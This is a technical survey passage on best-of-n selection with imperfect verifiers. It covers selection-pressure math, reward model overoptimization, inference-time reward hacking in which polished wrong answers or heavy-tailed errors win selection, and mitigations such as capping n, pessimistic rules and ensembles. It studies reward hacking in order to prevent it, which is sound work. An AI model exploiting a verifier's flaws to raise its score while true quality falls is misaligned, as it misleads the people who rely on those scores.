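| Candidates | Pressure (nats) | Pressure (bits) | Gain, perfect verifier | Gain, ρ = 0.5 |
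|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.65 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.58 | 2.34 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.52 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| 3,000 | 7.01 | 10.11 | 3.54 | 1.77 |

The gains are in standard deviations of true reward. If a generator's essays average 60 marks with a standard deviation of 10, the best of 16 averages about 78 with a perfect verifier and about 69 with ρ = 0.5. The verifier's score for the winner is equally far above the average score in both cases. With ρ = 0.5, half of the winner's apparent advantage is therefore luck, and reporting the proxy reward of selected answers overstates the improvement by a factor of two.

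Beirami and colleagues proved that the highest-scoring of n candidates outscores a fresh single answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 94% for 16 candidates. In the normal model with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between score and true quality, the winner of 16 is truly better than a fresh answer only about 74% of the time.

More candidates can make up for a weaker verifier, but it takes many more. To match what a perfect verifier gains from 16 candidates, a verifier with ρ = 0.5 needs enough candidates to double the expected maximum from 1.77 to 3.53. By the exact calculation, that takes just under 3,000. Reddy M and Karmakar also use the √(2 ln n) approximation to derive a shortcut, in which the weaker verifier needs n^(1/ρ²) candidates. Here the shortcut gives 16⁴, or 65,536, which is more than twenty times too many. It overstates what the perfect verifier achieves with 16 candidates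 and so sets the target too high. In their simulations with n between 4 and 16, the shortcut overstated the required number by 8 to 24 times, while the exact calculation was within 3.4%.

### The most that any selection can gain

If true rewards are normally distributed, a better selection rule would get only slightly more out of the same selection pressure. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives a short proof that starts from a general inequality. For any quantity f that depends on the answer, the average of f after selection is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f before selection.

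Let the true reward R have mean μ and standard deviation σ under the generator, let the divergence be at most K nats, and choose f = t(R − μ) for some positive number t. For a normal reward, the average of e^f before selection is e^(t²σ²/2). The inequality then becomes

t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. This holds for every positive t, so it holds for the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, t = √(2K)/σ, and

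gain ≤ σ√(2K)

The ceiling can be reached by multiplying the probability of each answer by e^(tR) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, which shifts the whole bell curve up by σ√(2K) without changing its width. Best-of-n with a perfect verifier comes close. At n = 16, the ceiling is √(2 × 1.84) = 1.92 standard deviations and the actual gain is 1.77. The gain stays between 91% and 95% of the ceiling for every n in the table. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) restates a related result that, when rewards cannot exceed some fixed limit, best-of-n approaches the distribution that earns the most reward for its divergence as n grows.

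A better verifier is therefore worth far more than a better selection rule. With ρ = 0.5 and 16 candidates, changing the rule could recover at most a few hundredths of a standard deviation on the true reward, while perfecting the scores would double the gain. (The amount of preference data behind a reward model sets a further limit.)

The square root comes from the shape of the bell curve. Mroueh showed that the same ceiling holds for any reward whose extremes are no more common than a normal distribution's, whatever the training or selection method. Rewards with more common extremes can exceed it. For example, if rewards are exponentially distributed, most answers are mediocre and a few are outstanding, and the best of 16 gains 2.38 standard deviations, above the normal ceiling of 1.92. A generator that occasionally produces outstanding answers therefore gains more from heavy sampling than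 a more consistent one with the same standard deviation, as long as the verifier can recognise them.

The square root only partly describes real reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the proxy reward eventually grew roughly as √K, but a straight line in √K fit the best-of-n results as a whole poorly, and the study found no satisfactory formula for them.

### The generator has to supply a spread of quality

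Measuring gains in standard deviations hides the generator's contribution. A gain of 1.77 standard deviations is about 18 marks when the essays' marks have a standard deviation of 10, but less than 2 marks when the standard deviation is 1.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Learn from What We HAVE*, separate the two contributions. They work on robots that must find out how an unfamiliar door or drawer opens. One model proposes several actions, and a verifier that has seen the results of earlier attempts picks one. In their analysis the verifier's score is the true reward plus independent noise, with σ_G for the spread of true reward among the proposals and σ_V for the size of the noise. The expected gain is

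E[max of n normals] × σ_G² / √(σ_G² + σ_V²)

This is the earlier formula in other units, with ρ = σ_G / √(σ_G² + σ_V²). A wider spread in quality now raises both the gain available from selection and the correlation, because larger differences are easier to detect through the same noise. The table gives the gain in marks from selecting the best of 16 essays. The last column holds the noise at 17.3 marks, so ρ = 0.5 when the spread is 10 marks.

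| Spread of true quality (standard deviation) | Perfect verifier | Noisy verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 marks | 17.7 | 8.8 |
| 5 marks | 8.8 | 2.4 |
| 1 mark | 1.8 | 0.1 |

Halving the spread in the answers' true quality halves the gain from a perfect verifier but removes almost three quarters of the gain from the noisy one. A verifier's correlation with true quality on one generator's answers is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will do on answers from a more consistent generator.

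On easy benchmarks, a strong generator's answers to a problem can all be equal in quality. Reddy M and Karmakar had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, write 32 to 48 programs for each problem in the programming collections MBPP and HumanEval. On half of the MBPP problems and 89% of the HumanEval problems, every program earned the same true reward, so no verifier could have improved on a random pick. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found a milder effect, in which a 6-billion-parameter generator produced better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one but gained less from selection.

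### Testing the model on real judges

Reddy M and Karmakar tested how well the correlation predicts a judge's performance on the problems where the programs differed. Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored the programs without running them, and the benchmarks' tests supplied the true reward. They measured performance as the average true reward of the judge's pick divided by that of the best available pick.

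Such a test can reuse one large batch of candidates for every n. OpenAI describes an estimator that averages over every possible subset of size n from that batch. A candidate wins every subset in which the other n − 1 candidates score lower, so its rank alone determines how often it wins.

A verifier's correlation with the true reward was a poor predictor of how much reward its picks earned. In a synthetic test of finding a program in a made-up language of ten commands, a simple learned verifier had a correlation of about 0.50 with the true reward, but its picks from 4,096 candidates earned only 32% of what the best picks earned. The language-model judges had a correlation of only about 0.12, yet their picks at n = 32 earned 74%.

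The linear correlation predicts poorly partly because it depends on the spacing between scores, while best-of-n uses only their order. If a judge gives most programs a score between 0.90 and 0.95, stretching that range would change the linear correlation without changing any pick. Reddy M and Karmakar therefore used a correlation between ranks instead. They assumed that the two rankings are related as they would be for a pair of normal variables (statisticians call a relation between rankings, separate from the original scales, a copula). They then simulated many selections and converted the winners' ranks back into the true rewards observed on each problem. This version predicted the weaker judge's results at n = 32 with a median error of about 4 percentage points, compared with 79 points for the linear correlation.

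The comparison covers only 21 problems and favors the rank-based version. Because the measure divides one total reward by another, a judge that picked at random from mostly good programs would score well. The rank-based simulation accounts for this because it starts from the actual distribution of true rewards, which a correlation alone does not include. So the improvement comes partly from using ranks and partly from using information about how good the average program was. On the synthetic task, the rank-based version was still off by about 14 points, with no clear advantage over the linear correlation. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to errors tied to particular features of the programs, which no single correlation can describe.

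They also found that the weaker judge's share of the best available reward fell as n grew, from 89% with 2 candidates to 75% with 32 on HumanEval, and they read this as selection pressure exposing the judge's flaws. But the normal model, which assumes the verifier is equally reliable at every n, also predicts a falling share whenever the average candidate has some value. If the average candidate is worth two standard deviations and ρ = 0.5, the predicted share falls from 89% to 75%. Those two values could be chosen to fit the two figures, so the match doesn't confirm the model, but it does show that the share can fall while the true reward keeps rising.

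### Why the model never predicts a decline

In the normal model, the true reward always rises with n when ρ is positive, because the expected maximum of n draws rises with n. Each doubling of n adds less than the one before, and a lower ρ makes every gain smaller. The rank-based version behaves the same way.

Because the noise is independent, the average true reward keeps rising with the score, however extreme the score. Among answers that score two standard deviations above average, the true reward averages 2ρ standard deviations above its own mean, and among answers that score four above, it averages 4ρ. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used this to test whether independent normal noise was the only flaw in its reward models. The true reward fell, which could never have happened if that were the only flaw, so the reward models must have had flaws of some other kind.

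One such flaw would be for the verifier to give its highest scores to a rare kind of polished wrong answer. If one in 10,000 of the generator's answers were of this kind, a best-of-16 system would generate one on about one question in 600, too rarely to affect the average or show up in the measured correlation. A best-of-10,000 system would generate one, and submit it, on 63% of questions.

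## When does more selection make the answer worse?

Heavy selection makes answers worse when the verifier gives its highest scores mostly to answers it overrates. In the earlier example, polished wrong answers make up one in 10,000 of the generator's output and outscore everything else. If each is two standard deviations worse than the average answer, and the verifier's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality on all the others, best-of-n gives these results.

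| Candidates | Chance of submitting a polished wrong answer | Average true reward (standard deviations above the generator's average) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.2% | 0.88 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.22 |
| 500 | 5% | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.28 |
| 3,000 | 26% | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −0.56 |

In the table, the winner's score keeps rising as the number of candidates grows, but its true reward peaks at around 500 candidates. Selection beyond that point is overoptimization, and the winner's true reward ends below that of a single unselected answer.

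Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare picking the highest-scoring answer to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value. The curse alone does not make answers worse, because with independent normal noise the true reward still rises with the number of candidates. Answers get worse only if errors become more common among the answers that strict selection reaches, or if the errors have unusually heavy tails.

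### When wrong answers have more variable scores

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct candidate and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores. Correct answers have mean μc and standard deviation σc, and wrong answers have μw and σw. With two candidates, selection helps if correct answers have the higher mean. With very many, the standard deviations decide, because the top score in each group grows roughly as its standard deviation times √(2 ln n). If wrong answers have a lower mean but a wider spread, accuracy therefore rises at first and later falls towards zero. Setting the two top scores equal gives a rough scale for the turning point:

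n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) )

If correct answers score 3 points higher on average, with standard deviations of 1 for correct and 2 for wrong answers, n* is about 90. Reducing the wrong answers' standard deviation to 1.5 raises n* to 66 million. Two verifiers that look much alike on ordinary answers can thus have very different limits. (Such a verifier has an ROC curve that is not concave, which is why the guarantee for concave curves does not protect it.)

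Yano and colleagues looked for this pattern in real scores. They used six reward models to score the 10,000 samples per problem that Brown and colleagues had released, covering 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Correct answers had the higher average score, but wrong answers often had the larger variance. One of the six, a 4-billion-parameter model, was mostly free of this problem. With more samples, accuracy sometimes rose slowly, sometimes levelled off and sometimes fell. A wider spread among wrong answers is therefore a warning sign, but accuracy may start to fall only with more samples than a user would ever draw.

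### Heavy-tailed errors

Even independent errors can undo the gain from selection if extreme errors are common enough. A distribution has a heavy tail when the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an independent error, keep only answers that score above a threshold, and then raise the threshold.

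If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward of the surviving answers grows without bound as selection increases. If the error has a heavy tail and the true reward has a sufficiently lighter one, that average returns to the generator's own. When a heavy-tailed and a light-tailed quantity have a very large sum, the heavy-tailed one nearly always accounts for most of it. The top-scoring answers then have huge errors and ordinary quality, so selection achieves nothing, though it does not push quality below the average as the polished wrong answers did.

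A limit on KL divergence gives no protection when scores are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that a tiny shift in probability towards the highest-scoring answers can then raise the average proxy reward by any amount while the divergence stays close to zero.

Measurements by Kwa and colleagues suggest that heavy-tailed errors are not the usual problem with reward models. On 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, an open reward model with 7 billion parameters gave scores that looked roughly normally distributed. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores found only modest ones, in text the generator would almost never write. Light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely. Kwa and colleagues also think that real errors are probably not independent of quality, so when more selection with such a reward model makes answers worse, the more likely cause is that it scores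 particular kinds of answer wrongly.

### The 2022 experiments

The gold reward model that Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI used in place of people in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by preference, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, with sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against a small model and graded the results with the large one. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the true reward:

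best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, α measures how fast the true reward rises at first, and β measures how fast overoptimization reduces that gain.

For best-of-n, the slope of R is α − 2βd, so the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It returns to zero at twice that d, or four times the divergence. If the peak is at 4 nats, or about 150 candidates, the gain disappears only at 16 nats, or about 24 million candidates. At 60,000 candidates, two thirds of the peak gain remains. A moderate overshoot in n therefore loses little of the gain when this formula holds. The true reward falls much faster in the example with polished wrong answers, so the formula is not a general law for verifiers with rare, severe flaws.

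Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which for a given α means that the peak is higher and comes after more selection. More preference data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The generator's size hardly affected where the peak fell, although Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes.

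In the reinforcement learning runs, a penalty on KL divergence raised the proxy reward at any given divergence but produced no measurable gain in true reward, so it worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The set-up dates from the GPT-3 era, and it leaves out one source of error because the 6-billion-parameter judge is itself an imperfect stand-in for people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found the same hump in methods that train directly on preferences with no separate reward model.

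### Stopping at the peak

The simplest remedy is to cap n, which also saves computation. The right cap is hard to find because the proxy reward keeps rising past it. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, which takes a set of answers with both proxy and true rewards and calculates the n with the highest expected true reward. Its drawback is that it needs true rewards for enough top-scoring answers.

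In best-of-n, the average true reward can change direction more than once as n grows, which makes the cap harder to find. Suppose the correct answers are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the verifier's scores and those between the 99th and 99.9th. Best-of-n then succeeds 41% of the time with one candidate, 63% with three, 28% with 20, 68% with 200 and 14% with 2,000. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that the average true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, whatever the bounded true reward, but this example contradicts it. Their conclusion does hold if the average true reward, plotted against the verifier's score, itself turns at most once. A verifier that confuses several kinds of answer may not meet that condition, so one observed dip does not prove that larger budgets are useless.

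Yano and colleagues set a cap on candidates for each question without using any marked answers. Once at least 32 candidates have been scored, their program fits two bell curves to the scores and treats the higher-scoring curve as the correct answers. It stops sampling if the lower-scoring curve is wider and the number of candidates has passed the estimated n*. They tested this rule with the reward model most prone to overoptimization. It beat ordinary best-of-n with fewer candidates where accuracy would have fallen, but it didn't improve accuracy where accuracy kept rising, and stopping early in those cases can only lower it. The rule also depends on the higher-scoring curve being the correct answers, so it would be unreliable on questions where the verifier prefers wrong ones.

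### How far preference data can carry selection

If a reward model learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers, there is a limit to how much selection those comparisons can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derived it in September 2026 in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

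√min(log M, K)

The model assumes that answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and that each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability q. The upper bound has two parts, one of which is a limit of σ√(2K) that applies to any selection rule, however good its information.

The other half comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Nothing is known about the rest, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected value of Z, the advantage over the average of the best compared answer that is relevant to the prompt, or zero if none is better than average. For any positive t, the average of e^(tZ) is at most 1 + 2qM·e^(t²σ²/2), because about 2qM of the compared answers are relevant at most. Taking logarithms gives

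t × gain ≤ log(1 + 2qM) + t²σ²/2

This is the inequality behind the KL ceiling with log(1 + 2qM) in place of K, and choosing the best t in the same way gives

gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2qM))

Both ceilings apply, so the lower one sets the limit. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and reward models that come within a constant factor of this limit. Data has steeply diminishing returns under this law, because doubling a ceiling set by the data requires quadrupling log(2qM), which would mean raising 2qM from 1,000 to a trillion. The law also suggests letting K grow in step with log M, since a larger divergence budget than that adds risk without raising the ceiling. The law describes how high the peak can be, but not how steeply the true reward falls afterwards.

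The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. Each then selected among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest average true reward at any n. They fitted a straight line to these peaks against each of four functions of M. The table gives the share of variation that each fit explains. In the noisy rows, random errors changed about a third of the preference labels.

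| Reward model | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact labels | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% | 57.1% |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels | 95.1% | 95.4% | 77.5% | 53.7% |
| 1.7 billion, noisy labels | 96.3% | 95.7% | 74.3% | 51.1% |

The experiment rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it barely distinguishes √log M from log M. Over this range √log M rises by only 40%, and its graph against log M is nearly straight. log M fits slightly better for the smallest model with noisy labels and almost as well in every other case, though statistical tests did favour √log M for the two larger models with exact labels. The true rewards were also not quite normally distributed, which the theory assumes they are, and the test used no human preferences. The data therefore support slow growth well, but the support for the exact square root comes more from the proof than from the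 data.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a similar model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* to reach a related conclusion about AI agents. They prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent that pursues a proxy reward produces disastrous outcomes unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the disaster and still gives valuable results.

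### A proof that best-of-n degrades

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask whether a different selection rule could avoid the decline. They compare the submitted answer with that of an ideal policy, which could be any better way of answering. They describe the difficulty with two numbers, ε and C. ε is the square root of the verifier's average squared error on the generator's answers. C measures how rare the ideal policy's answers are for the generator. It is the ratio of an answer's probability under the ideal policy to its probability under the generator, averaged over the ideal policy's answers. Huang and colleagues call C coverage, but it differs from the coverage that pass@n measures. If the ideal policy gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the generator, and the generator is right with probability p, then C = 1/p.

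Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, best-of-n falls short of the ideal policy by at most

C/n + ε√n

The first term is the risk of not drawing a good enough answer, which shrinks as n grows. The second comes from the verifier's errors. Best-of-n can make any answer up to n times as likely, so it can multiply the average squared error by n. If one answer in 10,000 has a true reward of 0 and a score of 1, and the verifier is otherwise perfect, then ε = 0.01. With 10,000 candidates, ε√n reaches 1, the full range of the reward scale.

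Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which best-of-n does lose about ε√n, since the bound alone does not show that a decline happens. They put the errors on rare answers, which seldom appear among the samples until n is large. In the worst case, even the best choice of n leaves a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), while the theoretical minimum for any rule is proportional to ε. With ε = 0.001, and again ignoring constants, these shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001.

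Their alternative rule, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of candidates from the strength of selection. It gives each candidate the weight

max(0, (score − λ)/β)

The user chooses β, and the program picks λ so that the weights average 1. The program goes through the candidates and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. This probability is zero for scores below λ and rises in proportion to the distance above it, so the top candidate is not always accepted. However many candidates the program draws, no answer becomes more than roughly 1/β times as likely as under the generator. As n grows, the output approaches one fixed distribution, and the guarantee no longer worsens. With the right β, the rule attains the theoretical minimum up to a constant. But the right β depends on C and ε, which a user rarely knows, and a small β requires many candidates.

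The pessimistic rule helped less in experiments than the theory might suggest. Huang and colleagues generated up to 8,192 candidates with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. On GSM8K, with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic rule by 12.4%. Many differences across the three benchmarks were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic rule, since it used the best β while best-of-n had to use all 8,192 candidates.

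Huang and colleagues suspect this is because the tasks had only right and wrong answers. Every correct answer is then equally good, so the ideal policy can raise the probability of each by the same factor, 1/p. The researchers proved that when no answer's probability needs to rise by much more than the average, best-of-n with a well-chosen n does about as well as any rule can.

### Judging by win rate

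Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the case against best-of-n depends on what one measures. They score a selection rule by its win rate, the chance that its answer is truly better than a fresh one from the generator, with ties counting half. They measure a verifier's error by how often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two answers is better. By these measures, best-of-n with the right n is as good as any rule up to a logarithmic factor, even when answers vary in quality rather than being simply right or wrong.

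The change of goal from average reward to win rate matters most. Suppose one essay in 1,000 is worth 1,000 marks and all the others are worth between 0 and 1. A rule that never finds the exceptional essay misses nearly all of the available average reward. But a random essay from the top 10% beats a newly drawn one 95% of the time, so finding the exceptional one adds at most five percentage points to the win rate. The earlier worst cases also concentrate a large reward on a few rare answers, so they barely affect the win rate.

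The new measure of error also fits best-of-n better, because doubling every score changes the squared error but not which candidate wins, and because developers usually train reward models on pairwise comparisons. But a low rate of disagreement does not guarantee a high average reward, since the few disagreements may involve the answers that matter most. The two analyses therefore do not contradict each other. Win rate suits chat answers that people compare side by side, while average reward is better where one very good or very bad answer outweighs many ordinary ones.

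In both analyses, best-of-n can get worse when n is too large. Sriraman and Block's bound on the damage grows as n times the rate at which the verifier's score and true quality rank a pair of answers differently. Like the 2025 bound, it describes the worst case and poorly predicts how any particular verifier will perform. For example, if score and true quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, they rank a third of all pairs differently. The bound then guarantees nothing beyond about three candidates, although the true reward in that model keeps rising with n.

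Sriraman and Block also give a simpler rule that avoids the decline. It draws n candidates and submits a random one from the top 1/k by score, where k is fixed in advance. In the example with polished wrong answers, if k = 500 and n = 10,000, the rule picks from the top 20, of which on average one is polished and wrong. The chance of submitting one falls from 63% to about 5%, and the average true reward is about 1.4 standard deviations instead of −0.56. Best-of-500 achieves about the same results with a twentieth of the candidates. The extra candidates protect against a bad choice of n but add very little quality, and someone still has to choose k.

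### Softer selection and several verifiers

Soft best-of-n is another way to rely less on the single highest score. It picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), where λ now controls how strongly the rule favors high scores. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues show that a well-chosen λ can avoid much of the decline, but a lower λ also loses some of the gain where the scores are accurate. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested the method with 75 candidate actions on models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. No single λ was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of verifier error, and the reported benefit was modest.

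Using several reward models can expose an error that only one of them makes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways of combining their scores. A plain average offers limited protection, because one model's very high score can still give a bad answer a high average. Taking the lowest score is safe if at least one model doesn't overrate the answer, but it also penalizes a good answer that any one model underrates. The third method subtracts a penalty from the average that grows with the models' disagreement. None of the three helps when every model makes the same mistake, which is likely if they share training data.

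Running several reward models also multiplies the computing resources needed for checking. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this burden by giving one model three scoring outputs. In reinforcement learning, training with this model reached a true reward similar to training with three full models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that ensembles reduce overoptimization without eliminating it, and instead uses pessimistic scoring with a single, unmodified reward model.

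## Is checking an answer easier than producing one, and for which tasks?

Developers often add a verifier because they assume that checking an answer is easier than producing one. This is true of a Sudoku. Filling in the grid can take an hour, while confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit once takes a minute or two. It is much less obviously true of recalling a fact, since someone who has never learned a country's capital has little to check a suggestion against. Even where a quick check exists, it helps a language model only if the model can carry it out.

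### What computer science has established

The standard example is 3-SAT, a logic problem. It has variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three variables to have a stated value. The task is to find values that meet every condition. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 combinations of values, but checking a proposed one takes a single pass through the list.

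The class NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and the class P contains those it can also solve quickly. ("Quickly" here means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying every possible group. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would make their solutions fundamentally harder to find than to check, but nobody has proved it.

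The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture, held that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, so that adding a certain number of variables would always double the work. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) gives the new running time as roughly 2 to the power of a multiple of n·log log n/√(log n), an exponent that grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another refutation, which a Claude model discovered. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean.

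3-SAT is still hard despite the refutation. The running time still grows faster than any fixed power of n, and the method gives no new results for some other NP problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a list of cities. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store.

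All these results describe how the work grows as the hardest problems get larger. As Fortnow and Gasarch point out, P could equal NP but the algorithm that proves it could be too slow to use, or P and NP could differ while existing programs still solve the problems people care about. Neither outcome would settle whether a language model is better at checking than at solving.

### Tasks with and without a shortcut

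In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei compares how hard tasks are to check with how hard they are to do. Sudokus and crosswords are much easier to check than to solve. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. An essay can take longer to fact-check than to write, and a new diet takes a moment to propose but years to test. Wei also counts a website like Instagram as easy to check because anyone can quickly see whether it works, though this only covers what visitors can see and would miss a security hole.

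Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem, and good tests make it possible to judge a program without reading it. This moves the effort to whoever prepares the key or the tests. Writing the key requires solving the problem, and test suites that cover too few cases let wrong programs pass, as the original HumanEval tests did.

A check can be useful even when it takes as much work as solving the problem. If a model adds two long numbers twice, it is unlikely to make the same slip both times, so comparing the totals will usually reveal an error. Asking a model twice for a date it never learned is less useful, because the same gap in its training affects both answers.

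### Defining the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the comparison into a quantity that researchers can measure. They filter a generator's answers by a verifier's scores, keeping those with high scores or giving them extra weight. The generation-verification gap is

gap = average quality after filtering − average quality before

A generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, however good the verifier is. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible there and then averages over the questions. Where answers are simply right or wrong, it is the average of

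(accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

Two questions are enough to show the difference.

| | Before | After | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 10/40 = 25% |
| Question B | 90% | 94% | 4 points | 4/10 = 40% |
| Average | 75% | 82% | 7 points | 32.5% |

Filtering adds more correct answers on question A, but it closes a larger share of the remaining shortfall on question B.

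For a verifier that accepts or rejects, the gap on one question is the verifier gain, p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR)/s, where p is the generator's accuracy, TPR and FPR are the verifier's true-positive and false-positive rates, and s is the chance that the verifier accepts an answer. Dividing by 1 − p gives the relative gap, p(TPR − FPR)/s. The relative gap rises with p even when the verifier's error rates stay the same, so a larger one is not enough to show that a model has become better at checking. For example, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, the relative gap is 62% at p = 0.2 and 86% at p = 0.8.

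### Models that check their own answers

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet tuned to follow instructions. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged each of its own answers in one of three ways. In the multiple-choice method, the score was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In the chain-of-thought method, the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. In the tournament method, it compared answers in pairs, and the winners advanced to the next round.

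The table shows the results for Qwen-1.5 on GSM8K when the models reasoned first and the researchers kept answers that scored at least 8.

| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
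| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

The relative gap rises with model size, apart from a dip at 7 billion parameters, while the plain gap shows no clear trend. Song and colleagues suggest that, with a suitable checking method, the relative gap grows linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute.

Some of that rise comes from the larger models' higher accuracy. If acceptance always multiplied the odds of being right by 1.2, the relative gap would go from 6% to 13% as accuracy went from a third to three quarters. The measured increase over about the same range, from 3.1% to 15.0%, is steeper, so the larger models probably do judge their answers better. (This is a rough comparison, because it treats all questions as equally hard.)

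The gains are modest. None of the methods raised any model's accuracy on GSM8K by more than 8 points, whereas majority vote had raised the accuracy of the much larger PaLM-540B by 18 points on the same benchmark.

Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves in this way, and the smallest Qwen-1.5 model fits that conclusion. The results are less clear for two other small models. The smallest Qwen-2 gained 4.6 points when the researchers kept the 30% of its answers that the multiple-choice method rated highest, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 gained 2.3. Neither gained a full point when it had to reason before judging. The multiple-choice method was also erratic for larger models. Keeping only the top-rated fifth of answers lowered the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 by 5.6 points.

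When one model judged another's answers, the gap grew with the verifier's size and shrank with the generator's. In the *Hard2Verify* tests, newer models also had more trouble with errors made by stronger generators.

The link with pretraining compute is less certain. When Song and colleagues repeated some of the tests on models tuned for chat and instructions, two Qwen families showed no steady rise with compute. The Llama-2 family showed one, but it had only three models. Today's reasoning models have gone through far more training after pretraining, so the original trend is a poor guide to how well they check their own work.

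### Sudoku and trivia

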